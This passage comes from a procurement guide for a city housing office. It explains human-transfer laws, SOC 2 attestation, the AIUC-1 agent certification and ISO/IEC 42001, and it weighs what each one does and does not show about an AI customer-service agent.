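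California's AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September, is less strict. A company must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. A company with commercially reasonable procedures complies even when it misses the target. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. According to PYMNTS, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a fixed time limit would push staff to end calls faster to reach the next person in the queue. Because of this risk, a buyer should measure how often problems are resolved after transfer, as well as waiting time.

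New York City's proposed rule for private companies would require them to transfer customers to a person in a single step. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) reports that if nobody is free, the company could instead offer an alternative such as a phone number, an email address or a message service with a reply deadline. A company that offered neither would be presumed to be deceiving its customers unless it could show otherwise, and it would have to keep records of its automated conversations for three years. National Law Review gives 19 November as the date of the public hearing, while Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gives 18 December, which is also the deadline for comments.

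The federal bill would let customers demand an immediate transfer to a person in the United States, according to *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025), a summary by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since the Senate sent the bill to a committee on 29 July 2025.

An American city housing office can still use the wording of these rules in its own standard. It could promise a one-step transfer at any point, an answer within three minutes for 95% of requests in office hours, and a call the next working day for everyone else. The vendor can be responsible for the transfer button, the triggers and the transfer of context, but the office has to provide the staff. To check both parts, an employee could pose as a resident at 20 random times each month, press the button and time the reply.

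## How SOC 2 works and what it says about an agent

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's attestation on a vendor's controls. A control is a procedure or technical safeguard with a definite purpose, such as closing an employee's account within one working day of their departure. The report covers matters the housing office can't check by testing its agent from outside, such as whether a developer who left the vendor in March can still open residents' conversations in June.

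### From the vendor's description to the accountant's opinion

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, publishes the criteria for SOC 2, and only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may sign a report. The work has four steps:

1. The vendor's management describes its system, including the services, software, staff and data involved, its main commitments to customers, and its controls.
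2. Management signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls are suitable and work.
3. The accountant tests the controls by questioning staff, watching procedures, inspecting documents and repeating some of the checks.
4. The accountant writes an opinion and lists the tests with their results, including exceptions, which are cases where a control didn't work as described.

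A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers only whether the controls were well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. For example, a Type 1 report could show that on 1 June the vendor had a rule about closing leavers' accounts, while a Type 2 report could show whether staff followed it throughout the period. *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*, a guide from the compliance vendor Nexurion, advises many companies to plan directly for Type 2, and a buyer should ask for a Type 2 report.

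Accountants usually test a sample. Suppose the vendor changed its agent's software or instructions 400 times last year, and its control requires a second developer to approve every change. The accountant picks 25 changes and looks for an approval on each. If 40 of the 400 changes had no approval, there is still a 7% chance that the sample includes none of them. If all 25 changes were approved, the accountant can be 95% confident that at most about 11% of the year's changes were unapproved.

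If one of the 25 has no approval, the accountant lists an exception and then judges whether the vendor's controls still meet the criterion. They often do, so a report with an "unqualified", or clean, opinion can still list several exceptions. A "qualified" opinion is clean except for a stated problem, and an "adverse" one means the problems are serious and widespread. An accountant who can't get enough evidence gives no opinion. A buyer who reads only the first page may miss an exception that matters, such as three former employees who kept access to customers' conversations.

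Vendors often advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified". In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, a podcast from the AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy, AICPA vice-president Amy Pawlicki objects to the term because it implies that every company with a report has done the same things. She also points out that a SOC 2 report gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. That level describes how much evidence the accountant needs before giving an opinion, not how much the opinion covers.

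### The five categories and their points of focus

The AICPA's trust services criteria fall into five categories, and the vendor chooses which ones its report covers:

| Category | What the controls should achieve | Possible control at the agent's vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Keep out people who have no right to the systems and data | Leavers lose access within one working day |
| Availability | Keep the service running as promised | A second data centre takes over within an hour |
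| Processing integrity | Make processing complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised | A program compares booking requests with the calendar every night |
| Confidentiality | Protect information that the vendor has agreed to keep confidential | Software deletes chat histories after 90 days |
| Privacy | Handle personal information as promised, from collection to disposal | Staff answer requests from people who want to see their data |

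Nearly every SOC 2 report covers security, because the security criteria also apply to the other four categories. The housing office would want confidentiality and privacy as well. Processing integrity comes closest to covering whether the agent books the right appointment, but a vendor can leave it out and still truthfully advertise a clean SOC 2 report.

Each category consists of criteria that the controls have to meet. One criterion requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its software. Below each criterion, the AICPA lists points of focus, which are features that suitable controls often have. One point of focus for software changes is a procedure for emergency changes. The accounting firm Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls don't have to address every point. The company and its auditor decide whether the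 controls materially meet the criterion.

### What the report leaves to customers and subcontractors

Some of a vendor's controls work only if the customer has controls of its own, which a SOC 2 report lists as "complementary user entity controls". The vendor of the housing agent might assume that the office closes the accounts of clerks who leave, gives each clerk only the necessary permissions, and reports suspicious activity. If the office forgets to close a former clerk's account, that person can still read conversations even though every control at the vendor works. The office should assign each item on the list to a named employee.

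A vendor can treat a subcontractor, such as its model provider, in two ways. Under the "inclusive" method, the description covers the subcontractor's relevant controls and the accountant tests them too. This requires the subcontractor to cooperate, and a large model provider is unlikely to cooperate with the accountant of every company that builds on its models. Most vendors therefore use the "carve-out" method, in which the description explains what the subcontractor does and which controls the vendor expects it to have, but the accountant doesn't test those controls.

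The vendor's supervision of its subcontractors stays in scope. In practice, this may mean an employee reads the model provider's SOC 2 report once a year and files a note. The office should also ask for that report and check whether it covers the service the vendor uses. The provider may in turn have carved out the company that runs its data centres.

### From SAS 70 to a routine request

No general law requires a software company to have a SOC 2 report. These reports grew out of a 1992 auditing standard, SAS 70, for businesses that outsourced work such as payroll. A mistake at the payroll firm could make its customers' accounts wrong, so each customer's auditor needed to know about the firm's controls. Under SAS 70, one accountant could examine the firm on behalf of all of those auditors.

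Technology companies later used SAS 70 reports to reassure customers about security, although the standard concerned financial reporting. In 2011 the AICPA introduced SOC 1 reports for controls that affect customers' financial statements and SOC 2 reports for security and the other four categories.

Customers then spread SOC 2 by asking for it. One report answered many of the questions each customer would otherwise have sent separately, and a vendor without one risked losing the sale. The criteria also require a company to manage the risks from its suppliers, so companies with a report tend to ask their own suppliers for one. On *We Get Privacy*, a podcast by the law firm Jackson Lewis, Eric Ratcliffe of the audit firm 360 Advanced says his firm hires a competitor every year for its own SOC 2 examination. He thinks demand has grown especially fast in the last three or four years. Pawlicki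 calls SOC 2 a "market imperative" for companies that handle other companies' data.

### How a clean report can cover an untested agent

Suppose the housing agent's vendor has a Type 2 report on security with a clean opinion and no exceptions. All of the following could still happen:

| Problem at the housing office | Related control at the vendor | What the accountant tested | What nobody tested |
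|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives a tenant's new address to a neighbour | A manager approves each employee's access | 25 new employee accounts | What the agent reveals in conversation |
| New instructions make the agent quote a wrong appeal deadline | A second developer approves each change | 25 changes | Whether the approved change made the answers worse |
| The model provider updates its model, and contact changes start to fail | The vendor reviews its suppliers once a year | The latest review | The update, which took place at a carved-out company |
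| A stranger's message tricks the agent into misusing a tool | An outside firm attacks the system once a year to find weaknesses | That the exercise took place and the vendor fixed what it found | Prompt injection, unless the outside firm tried it |

A vendor can follow every control perfectly, and the accountant can do excellent work, without anyone holding a set number of conversations with the agent and counting the failures. The SOC 2 criteria don't require that test.

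Adding processing integrity would help only partly. If the vendor promises that 98% of bookings will be correct and measures this every month, the accountant can check that the measurements were made and that somebody acted on bad results. But the vendor still chooses the target and the test requests. If it chooses 200 easy questions, the accountant can confirm that the agent passed them and doesn't have to write harder ones. The office's own hidden tests are better evidence of how the agent behaves.

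The report may also cover a different product. A company that has sold ordinary chat software for years may have a SOC 2 report that predates its agent. The office should therefore look for the agent's name in the system description and compare the end of the report's period with the agent's launch date. Vendors often cover the months after that period with a "bridge letter", which is only their own statement that nothing important has changed. A vendor can switch to a new model in those months.

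A sound Type 2 report still gives the office evidence that it couldn't easily collect itself. It shows that an independent accountant examined how the vendor grants access, approves changes, handles incidents and supervises suppliers, and found that these procedures worked in the cases tested. These procedures matter when an agent has credentials for a tenancy database. The thieves who stole Drift's tokens broke into the kind of systems that a SOC 2 security examination can cover. A clean report can't rule out such a theft, but a vendor that has never had an outsider check its access controls is a greater risk.

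The system description must disclose incidents during the period that caused the vendor to fall significantly short of its commitments. It also shows which kinds of work the vendor hands to subcontractors.

### The dispute over "fast and easy" reports

A SOC 2 report is only as reliable as the accountant's work behind it. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, a February 2026 article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, raises this concern about companies that sell software for preparing SOC 2 reports. The software connects to a client's systems and gathers evidence automatically, which saves the client from sending dozens of screenshots. The accountants quoted in the article welcome this but object to how some of the companies sell the software.

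Most of these companies aren't accounting firms and can't give an opinion themselves, so some refer clients to a network of accountants, often small firms. The companies may advertise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, and sometimes mention thousands of reports a year. Accountants who depend on the referrals have a reason to hurry, and may take the client's word when they should inspect records, or reuse the same text for every client. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman describes one provider's reports as "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it".

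The software companies reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient, and some in the profession partly agree. Accounting Today's *SOC 2 reports reimagined from burden to business enabler* argues that auditors who avoid the tools to keep the work "hard" miss the chance to offer something more valuable than paperwork. Cheaper reports would also help small vendors that struggle to meet buyers' demands for evidence.

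The accountants who complain work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, and they give no figures on how many reports are bad. Pawlicki herself says that most companies hire credible firms and most firms use the tools properly. But a buyer can check the complaint about identical reports. The housing office probably holds SOC 2 reports from several of its software suppliers. If two reports from the same accountant list the same risks, sample sizes and tests for very different products, the office has good reason to doubt both.

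The AICPA has responded through peer review, in which accountants inspect one another's work, normally every three years. In May 2026 it told reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. A reviewer who finds implausibly short timelines or other warning signs should select several engagements, often about five, led by different partners, and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. If risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm didn't adapt its work to each client, the engagements count as "nonconforming". The firm may then have to change its quality system or let an outsider review its completed work. The AICPA also planned for its staff to contact the leaders of such reviews early, starting on 1 June. The hours a firm spends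 on each engagement are now also a risk factor, discussed in a separate article in the AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026).

Buyers can look up an accounting firm's peer review status and the date of its last review in an AICPA database, according to Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026). A good result is reassuring but may be up to three years old, so it may predate the stricter checks. Plante Moran, itself an accounting firm, also suggests asking whether the auditor has a relationship with a tool provider. If it does, the office should ask who set the scope and timetable and whether the accountant could get evidence directly. Contract terms that limit the accountant on these points can threaten independence, according to Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements ethics risks with tool providers*.

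### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer called "DeepDelver", who claimed to be a former customer, made far more serious accusations against Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. The writer alleged that Delve had fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and for the security standard ISO 27001, and had sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports (IANS, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026). The writer also alleged that Delve hid this from its clients, making them "complicit without their knowledge" (quoted in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, 2026).

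Delve's founders denied the allegations in a video on 3 April. They said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign of invented claims and selected screenshots. They defended the company's policy templates as industry standard. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that chief executive Karun Kaushik conceded that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard". He apologised to customers for the inconvenience and announced a new network of auditors, with free repeat audits and security tests for every customer. The start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways with Delve.

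An anonymous post and a company's denial don't establish that any particular report was false, and the offer of new audits isn't an admission of fraud. But the affair does show that a vendor could give buyers a worthless report in good faith. IANS says that companies that relied on flawed certifications may bear the legal consequences. If the housing office's vendor got its report through a provider facing such accusations, the office could ask for a new examination by a firm that the provider didn't choose. Meanwhile, it could treat the vendor's security claims as unproven.

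### What the October 2026 draft would change

In October 2026 the AICPA published an exposure draft, a proposal for public comment, that would revise the trust services criteria. An August note by the Cloud Security Alliance, which stated that no such draft existed, is therefore out of date. The draft would merge overlapping criteria, drop some, add requirements where the AICPA sees a need for more attention, and make the wording more consistent, as Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports. It also contains new points of focus on:

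- AI governance and the monitoring of models;
- prompt manipulation, which would include prompt injection;
- data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model learns from;
- the management of training data;
- disclosure that an output came from AI;
- risks from automated decisions.

The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors may adopt them earlier. A vendor whose first examination under them covers all of 2028 would have a report in early 2029.

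These subjects are the right ones for an agent, but a point of focus is much weaker than a required test, because a vendor can skip it or choose how to address it. The table gives invented examples of the difference:

| Subject | How a vendor might address a point of focus | What a required test could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of models | A manager looks at a chart of complaints every month | The same 300 tasks after every model change, with all failures listed |
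| Prompt manipulation | The yearly risk assessment includes a paragraph on it | 1,000 attempts by skilled attackers, with the number that succeeded |
| Training data | A policy names the person who approves any use of customers' messages | A search of the training data for a sample of marked conversations |

For the items in the middle column, the accountant would check that the manager looked at the chart or that the paragraph existed, so the housing office would still not know how often the agent fails.

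The last revision is a reason not to expect too much. In autumn 2022 the AICPA updated its points of focus to cover new technological threats and questions of confidentiality and privacy, but left the criteria themselves unchanged, according to the accounting firm EY (2022). Companies could keep their existing scope and controls, according to Crowe's *Impact of AICPA SOC 2 updates*, though EY encouraged them to consider whether their controls needed changes.

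The new points may still have some effect. Once prompt manipulation is on the list, an accountant has a reason to ask about it, and a company that sells a public-facing agent would find it hard to argue that the risk doesn't apply. The final text may also be stricter, since this time the draft changes the criteria too. In November the AICPA separately asked for comments on the criteria for system descriptions, according to O'Bannon's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). That could matter to buyers, who need the description to find out whether a report covers the agent. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the AICPA is also developing a separate assurance certification for AI systems and agents with AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1.

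Vendors write their own controls, so the housing office could ask its vendor to add one to the next description without waiting for new criteria. For example, the control could be that customers get 30 days' notice of every planned model change and can keep the old version until they have run their tests. The accountant could then pick a sample of model changes, compare the notice dates with the release dates, and list any late notice as an exception.

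## Certificates for agents and for AI management

An outside body sets the requirements for a certificate, whereas vendors define their own SOC 2 controls. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, also requires outsiders to test the agent itself.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, publishes the standard. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine certification and audits with insurance. ("Underwriting" means deciding which risks to insure and at what price.) AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so a buyer needs to know which release a certificate refers to.

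### Six domains and 51 requirements

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, includes the requirements and controls of the 15 July release. It has 51 requirements in force:

| Domain | Requirements | What one of them would mean at the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | No other customer of the vendor can see residents' data |
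| Security | 10 | The vendor's software detects attempts at prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | The agent doesn't give medical advice |
| Reliability | 4 | The agent doesn't make up appeal deadlines |
| Accountability | 15 | The vendor has a plan for telling customers about a failure |
| Society | 2 | Nobody can use the agent to plan a cyber attack |

Some requirements apply only to certain agents, such as those that write code, and others are optional for everyone. AIUC's submission describes at least five optional ones: flagging risky outputs for human review, monitoring outputs by type of risk, letting users intervene, running a quality management system, and documenting how the system works. A vendor can therefore get a certificate without regularly sampling its agent's live conversations.

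Each requirement consists of controls. The vendor "should" have the core controls and "may" add the supplemental ones, so a vendor can meet a mandatory requirement without any of its supplemental controls.

Six of the 51 requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. These tests cover hostile inputs, harmful outputs, off-topic outputs, risks specific to the customer, hallucinations (statements the model makes up) and tool calls. For most of the other requirements, the evidence is a document, a setting or a piece of code. myctrl.tools' *E015 Log model activity*, a copy of the logging requirement from an early 2026 release, lists a screenshot of the logging configuration or a few sample entries as typical evidence. The vendor has to provide this once a year. myctrl.tools' *D002 Third-party testing for hallucinations* lists a report of the test results as evidence. For the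 two society requirements, the core evidence is the model provider's own test results, which the vendor only has to pass on.

### What a certified vendor can leave out

For each kind of evidence that buyers ask for, AIUC-1 has at least one relevant requirement:

| Evidence | Requirement | Core controls | Supplemental controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | D004, outside testing of tool calls | Appoint qualified testers, test every quarter, and document the scope, results and repairs | None |
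| Audit logs | E015, logging of activity | Log enough to investigate incidents; set retention periods and limit access | Record every tool call with its values and result; make the logs tamper-evident |
| Data handling | A001, policy on input data | Tell customers how the vendor uses their data and how long it keeps them; enforce deletion by technical means | Handle users' requests to see or delete their data |
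| Escalation | C009, feedback and intervention (optional) | Let users stop or redirect the agent and report problems | Review the feedback regularly |

Under D004, testers look for tool calls that are unauthorised, reach restricted information or go beyond the agent's job. An agent that changed a neighbour's record would fail such a test. But if a resident types 555 0142 and the agent enters 555 0124, a tester looking for unauthorised actions may not notice, because the agent used a permitted tool on the right record. None of the 51 requirements obliges an outsider to measure how often the agent handles ordinary requests correctly. D004 sets no minimum number of test runs or maximum failure rate.

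The housing office could partly close this gap with another requirement, C012, which covers third-party testing of the high-risk outputs on the vendor's own risk list. If the vendor adds "enters wrong contact details" to that list, there is a good case for testing for that error every three months.

The logging requirement is similarly weak because logging every tool call with its values is a supplemental control. A certified vendor may therefore be unable to show, for example, which phone number its agent entered. Yet in its submission, AIUC advised regulators to rely on records that include tool calls "with parameters and results". A buyer can quote this advice when asking a vendor for the supplemental control.

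A001 requires disclosure but doesn't restrict what the vendor does with the data. A vendor that trains its product on residents' messages can meet the requirement by telling its customers that it does. The contract therefore still has to ban such training.

AIUC-1 is weakest on escalation. The two closest requirements, C007 and C009, are optional. C007 covers flagging risky outputs, but the procedure for having a person review them is supplemental. C009 lets a user stop the agent, which is of little use to a resident who needs to speak to somebody. Staff approval for sensitive tool calls is also supplemental. An agent that never transfers anyone to a person could therefore be certified. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page from the maker of a certified customer service agent, nevertheless lists "weak escalation controls" among the risks the standard covers. The office should ask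 the vendor which optional requirements and supplemental controls its audit covered.

### How a vendor gets the certificate

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), a guide by the first audit firm to join the scheme, explains how a vendor prepares for certification. The Cloud Security Alliance has republished it. Together with the later retests, the process looks like this:

1. **Scoping.** The vendor chooses an agent to certify. Schellman recommends starting with those that carry the highest risk.
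2. **Closing gaps.** The vendor compares its controls with the requirements, and AIUC's staff help it fix whatever is missing.
3. **Attacks on the agent.** AIUC tests the agent for hallucinations, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs.
4. **Audit.** An outside firm reviews the evidence and writes a report. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that does these audits, the evidence includes the code, configuration and logs of the live product.
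5. **Certificate.** AIUC reviews the results and issues a certificate, which is valid for 12 months.
6. **Retests.** AIUC repeats its tests at least every three months, and the auditor returns after a year.

Fin puts the time needed at four to ten weeks.

In the second step, AIUC helps the vendor prepare for a test that AIUC itself runs and a certificate that it issues. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, forbids certifiers to offer such consultancy because they would end up judging their own advice. The standard doesn't apply to AIUC-1, but the same concern does.

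Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that AIUC has published no procedure or grace period for certified agents that fail a retest. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it gains if vendors worry about failing, but buyers also need to know what happens after a failure. The housing office could require its vendor to report a failed retest within five working days and describe every failure that involved a tool the office uses.

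A vendor may also switch to a new model the day after a retest. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to decide which changes need formal approval, name the person who approves them, and run its own tests before release, but AIUC's next scheduled test could be almost three months away.

Even without such a change, the certified agent may differ from the one residents use, because the housing office will add its own rules, its staff calendar and a connection to the tenancy database. In its submission, AIUC proposed telling banks that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a particular use is properly set up. The same applies to a city office. Staff should compare the certificate's scope with the configuration record and run their own tests on every tool that isn't in both.

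### What certified vendors have published

Several well-known AI companies already hold the certificate. KPMG, which has one for an agent of its own, names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. Fin is Intercom's customer service agent. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, was the first company certified, according to Mindgard.

Sensiba's first audit was of Cresta, which also sells AI for customer service. AIUC observed the audit, a procedure known as a witness audit, before giving Sensiba full accreditation in autumn 2026. Sensiba announced that it had carried out the audit but did not announce a certificate, so a buyer should ask Cresta for one.

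Buyers need to know which agent a certificate covers, as well as which company holds it. KPMG's list includes Cursor, whose support bot invented a rule about logging in on one device, but it doesn't specify which of Cursor's agents has the certificate. Cursor's main product is a coding tool, and a certificate for that tool wouldn't help a customer who gets a wrong answer from the support bot.

Announcements usually give the number of test scenarios but not the results. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms, describes "thousands of adversarial scenarios" and testing at least every quarter, but gives no pass rate or example of a failure. Mindgard puts the number at over 5,000. The anonymous wiki *AIUC-1* (ai-era.pages.dev) quotes an announcement by the automation company UiPath that mentions more than 2,000.

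Buyers can read too much into these numbers because, as Mindgard explains, the 5,000 scenarios include many versions of the same attacks, such as one prompt injection in several languages. If 100 scenarios tested attempts to change another person's contact details and the agent resisted them all, the upper bound on its failure rate for that attack would still be about 3%. Scenarios about other tools wouldn't lower it. The office should ask how many scenarios used the tools its own agent has, how many of those attacks succeeded at first, and how many still succeeded after repairs.

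AIUC has reported that, overall, 9% of interactions contained a hallucination and 8% a wrong tool action. At those rates, the housing office would have 180 conversations a day with a hallucination and 160 with a wrong action, if each conversation counted as one interaction. This estimate holds only if AIUC's interactions resemble the office's. Hostile test users would produce more failures than ordinary residents, and agents tested before repairs would do worse than certified ones. The number and type of agents tested also matter. Without these details, the figures can't show how a certified housing agent would perform.

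KPMG's certificate covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff by voice to collect their expertise. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that the certification is "evidence of rigor" but doesn't eliminate risks.

### The agreement with the accountants

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA announced a joint offering with AIUC. Bramwell reports that the two organisations present it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 combined.

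The two schemes complement each other well. A SOC 2 report can show whether the vendor closes the accounts of staff who leave, and AIUC's tests can show whether a stranger can talk the agent into misusing a tool. Under the existing rules of the two schemes, a licensed accountant signs the SOC 2 opinion and AIUC issues the AIUC-1 certificate. A buyer who is offered the combined product should ask for both documents and check three things:

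- whether both name the same agent, since a SOC 2 report may describe the vendor's whole platform;
- which dates each covers, since the SOC 2 period may end months before AIUC's latest tests;
- whether the accountant's opinion extends to AIUC's test results or only to the fact that AIUC ran the tests.

The AICPA's involvement gives AIUC-1 some support from outside the company that wrote it. But several accounting firms, including Schellman and Sensiba, have a commercial interest in the scheme because they earn fees from AIUC-1 audits.

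STAR, a public registry of security assessments run by the Cloud Security Alliance, also includes AIUC-1 certificates. The Alliance (2026) announced the addition on 30 June. A buyer can use the registry to look for a certificate without relying on the vendor's website. A listing doesn't involve a separate assessment of the agent, and the Alliance isn't neutral, because it helped develop AIUC-1, according to Schellman (2026).

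### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

A vendor may offer a different certificate, for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 that covers how an organisation manages AI. A buyer could easily mistake this certificate for proof that the agent works. The standard requires a policy, clear responsibilities, assessments of risks and effects on people, internal audits, regular management reviews, and a procedure for correcting faults. An annex lists controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

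An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor assessing the housing agent's vendor might ask for the risk assessment on wrong contact details, interview the person responsible for that risk, and follow one complaint from the customer's first email to the fix. The auditor doesn't have to talk to the agent. A vendor could meet the standard even if its agent mishandles 20 conversations a day, as long as the vendor looks for such faults and works on them. Knowing that a vendor meets the standard is still useful, because a vendor without a complaints procedure will probably fix its agent more slowly.

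The certificate's great strength is that the certifiers are supervised. National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check whether a certifier is competent and impartial. They apply ISO/IEC 17021-1, which forbids certifiers from offering consultancy, and watch auditors at work. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under international agreements. The American firm AARC-360 gained accreditation in January 2026 to certify other organisations' AI management systems (AARC-360, *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status*, 2026).

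Certifiers are accredited only for particular standards. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) for Schellman covers certificates for information security management, so it would not have supported a certificate for AI management. A buyer should check that the certifier's current schedule includes ISO/IEC 42001. Unaccredited certifiers can also issue certificates, which may look much like accredited ones.

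An audit firm can have different accreditors for different schemes. ANAB, UKAS and their Dutch counterpart, RvA, accredit the British standards body BSI for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI also audits vendors' controls for AIUC-1, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and AIUC is the accrediting body for that scheme.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | A named agent | An organisation's management of AI |
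| Who wrote it | AIUC, with advice from security executives | International committees of national standards bodies |
| Who tests the agent | AIUC, at least every three months | Nobody from outside has to |
| Who issues the certificate | AIUC | The certifier that did the audit |
| Who accredits the auditors | AIUC | National accreditation bodies |
| How long it lasts | 12 months | Usually three years, with yearly checks |

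A buyer who can get only one of the two certificates should prefer AIUC-1 for evidence about the agent's behaviour, or ISO/IEC 42001 for evidence about the company behind it.

### One company in five roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most serious problem with the scheme. He cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who has argued that it creates a conflict of interest at every step.

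Such a conflict can matter even if nobody cheats. If too many vendors fail a test, AIUC can correct the test or make it easier, and either change may look like a routine quarterly update. A vendor that fails also can't buy the insurance. An auditor that thinks AIUC's tests are too easy would have to say so to the company that decides whether it can keep auditing.

Zeltser adds two objections that also apply to SOC 2. The vendor chooses the scope, and AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which tools and data flows count as part of the agent. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and audit firms that want repeat business have a reason not to be too strict.

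AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board proposes a definition of an agent and a wider definition of an "agentic system", which includes the tools, permissions, memory and human oversight around the agent. If AIUC required every certificate to describe the whole agentic system, vendors would have much less room to choose a convenient scope.

Certified companies also help shape the standard. KPMG announced that it would join the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group of more than 250 security leaders from large companies. ElevenLabs and UiPath contributed technical advice, according to Mindgard. Practitioners know where agents fail, so their advice probably makes the requirements more realistic, but it also gives companies a say in how strictly they are assessed.

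### How well the credit-rating comparison fits

The closest precedent Zeltser gives is the credit-rating business. A company that sells bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay, and investors rely on that rating. Having the borrower as the agency's customer contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, has made a more favourable comparison with credit ratings. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, describes AIUC-1 as modelled on SOC 2 and on the ratings of Moody's, one of the largest agencies.

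The comparison with credit rating agencies fits in one important way, because the vendor pays for a judgement that the housing office relies on. It fits less well in two others. A borrower unhappy with one agency could go to a competitor, which put pressure on all the agencies to give generous ratings. AIUC has no direct competitor yet, so a vendor can choose its auditor but not an easier AIUC-1 test. Investors also had to wait years to find out whether a borrower would repay, while the housing office can put 300 hidden requests to an agent this week and compare the results with the certificate.

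The lack of a competitor also creates a risk, because if AIUC's tests miss a type of attack, they miss it for every certified agent. AIUC itself warns in its submission that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence".

### Does AIUC pay when a certified agent fails?

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business keeps them honest, because losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar argument. It opposes letting developers of the most advanced AI pick their own safety auditors and instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments.

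AIUC's arrangement differs from that proposal because most of the capital at risk appears not to be AIUC's own. According to Mindgard, AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs the policies, sets the prices and earns a commission, while a licensed partner carries the risk and pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one partner. AIUC may earn an extra commission when claims are low.

Suppose, as an invented example, that certified vendors pay $2 million a year in premiums. AIUC keeps 20% as commission, or $400,000, and gets another 5%, or $100,000, if claims stay low. In a bad year, claims reach $3 million. The insurer pays all of it, while AIUC loses its $100,000 bonus and keeps the $400,000. AIUC would still have reason to worry about claims, because an insurer that loses money may raise its prices or end the partnership, but this is a weaker incentive than having to pay the $3 million.

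The incentive also depends on whether the vendor has bought insurance, which it can buy separately after certification. If an uninsured vendor's agent sends a resident's address to a stranger, AIUC loses no commission. Its reputation may suffer, but a credit-rating agency faces the same risk.

Even an insured vendor's policy covers only some losses. The first one, which AIUC arranged for ElevenLabs in February 2026, covers financial loss from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest. How much of a loss the insurer would bear depends on three terms that a buyer can ask to see:

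| Term | What it does | How it could weaken the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Sets the most the insurer will pay | Losses above the limit cost the insurer nothing |
| Exclusions | List losses the policy doesn't cover | If prompt injection is excluded, successful attacks produce no claims |
| Deductible | Makes the vendor pay the first part of each loss | Small losses never reach the insurer |

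The deductible matters most for an agent that deals with the public, because its failures tend to be frequent and small. Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt 812 dollars, which would probably fall below a large company's deductible. A resident who misses a repair because the agent gave them a wrong phone number may lose a day's pay and never make a claim. An agent could give wrong numbers to 20 residents a day without costing an insurer anything.

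AIUC's reply is therefore most convincing for large losses at insured vendors, such as a leak of the whole tenancy database. Its insurance business gives it little reason to be strict about everyday mistakes. If the housing office's vendor cites insurance as a reason to trust its certificate, the office should ask for the policy's limit, exclusions and deductible, and whether the policy covers claims by the office and its residents or only the vendor's own losses.

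## What could make assurance a condition of purchase, and keep it honest

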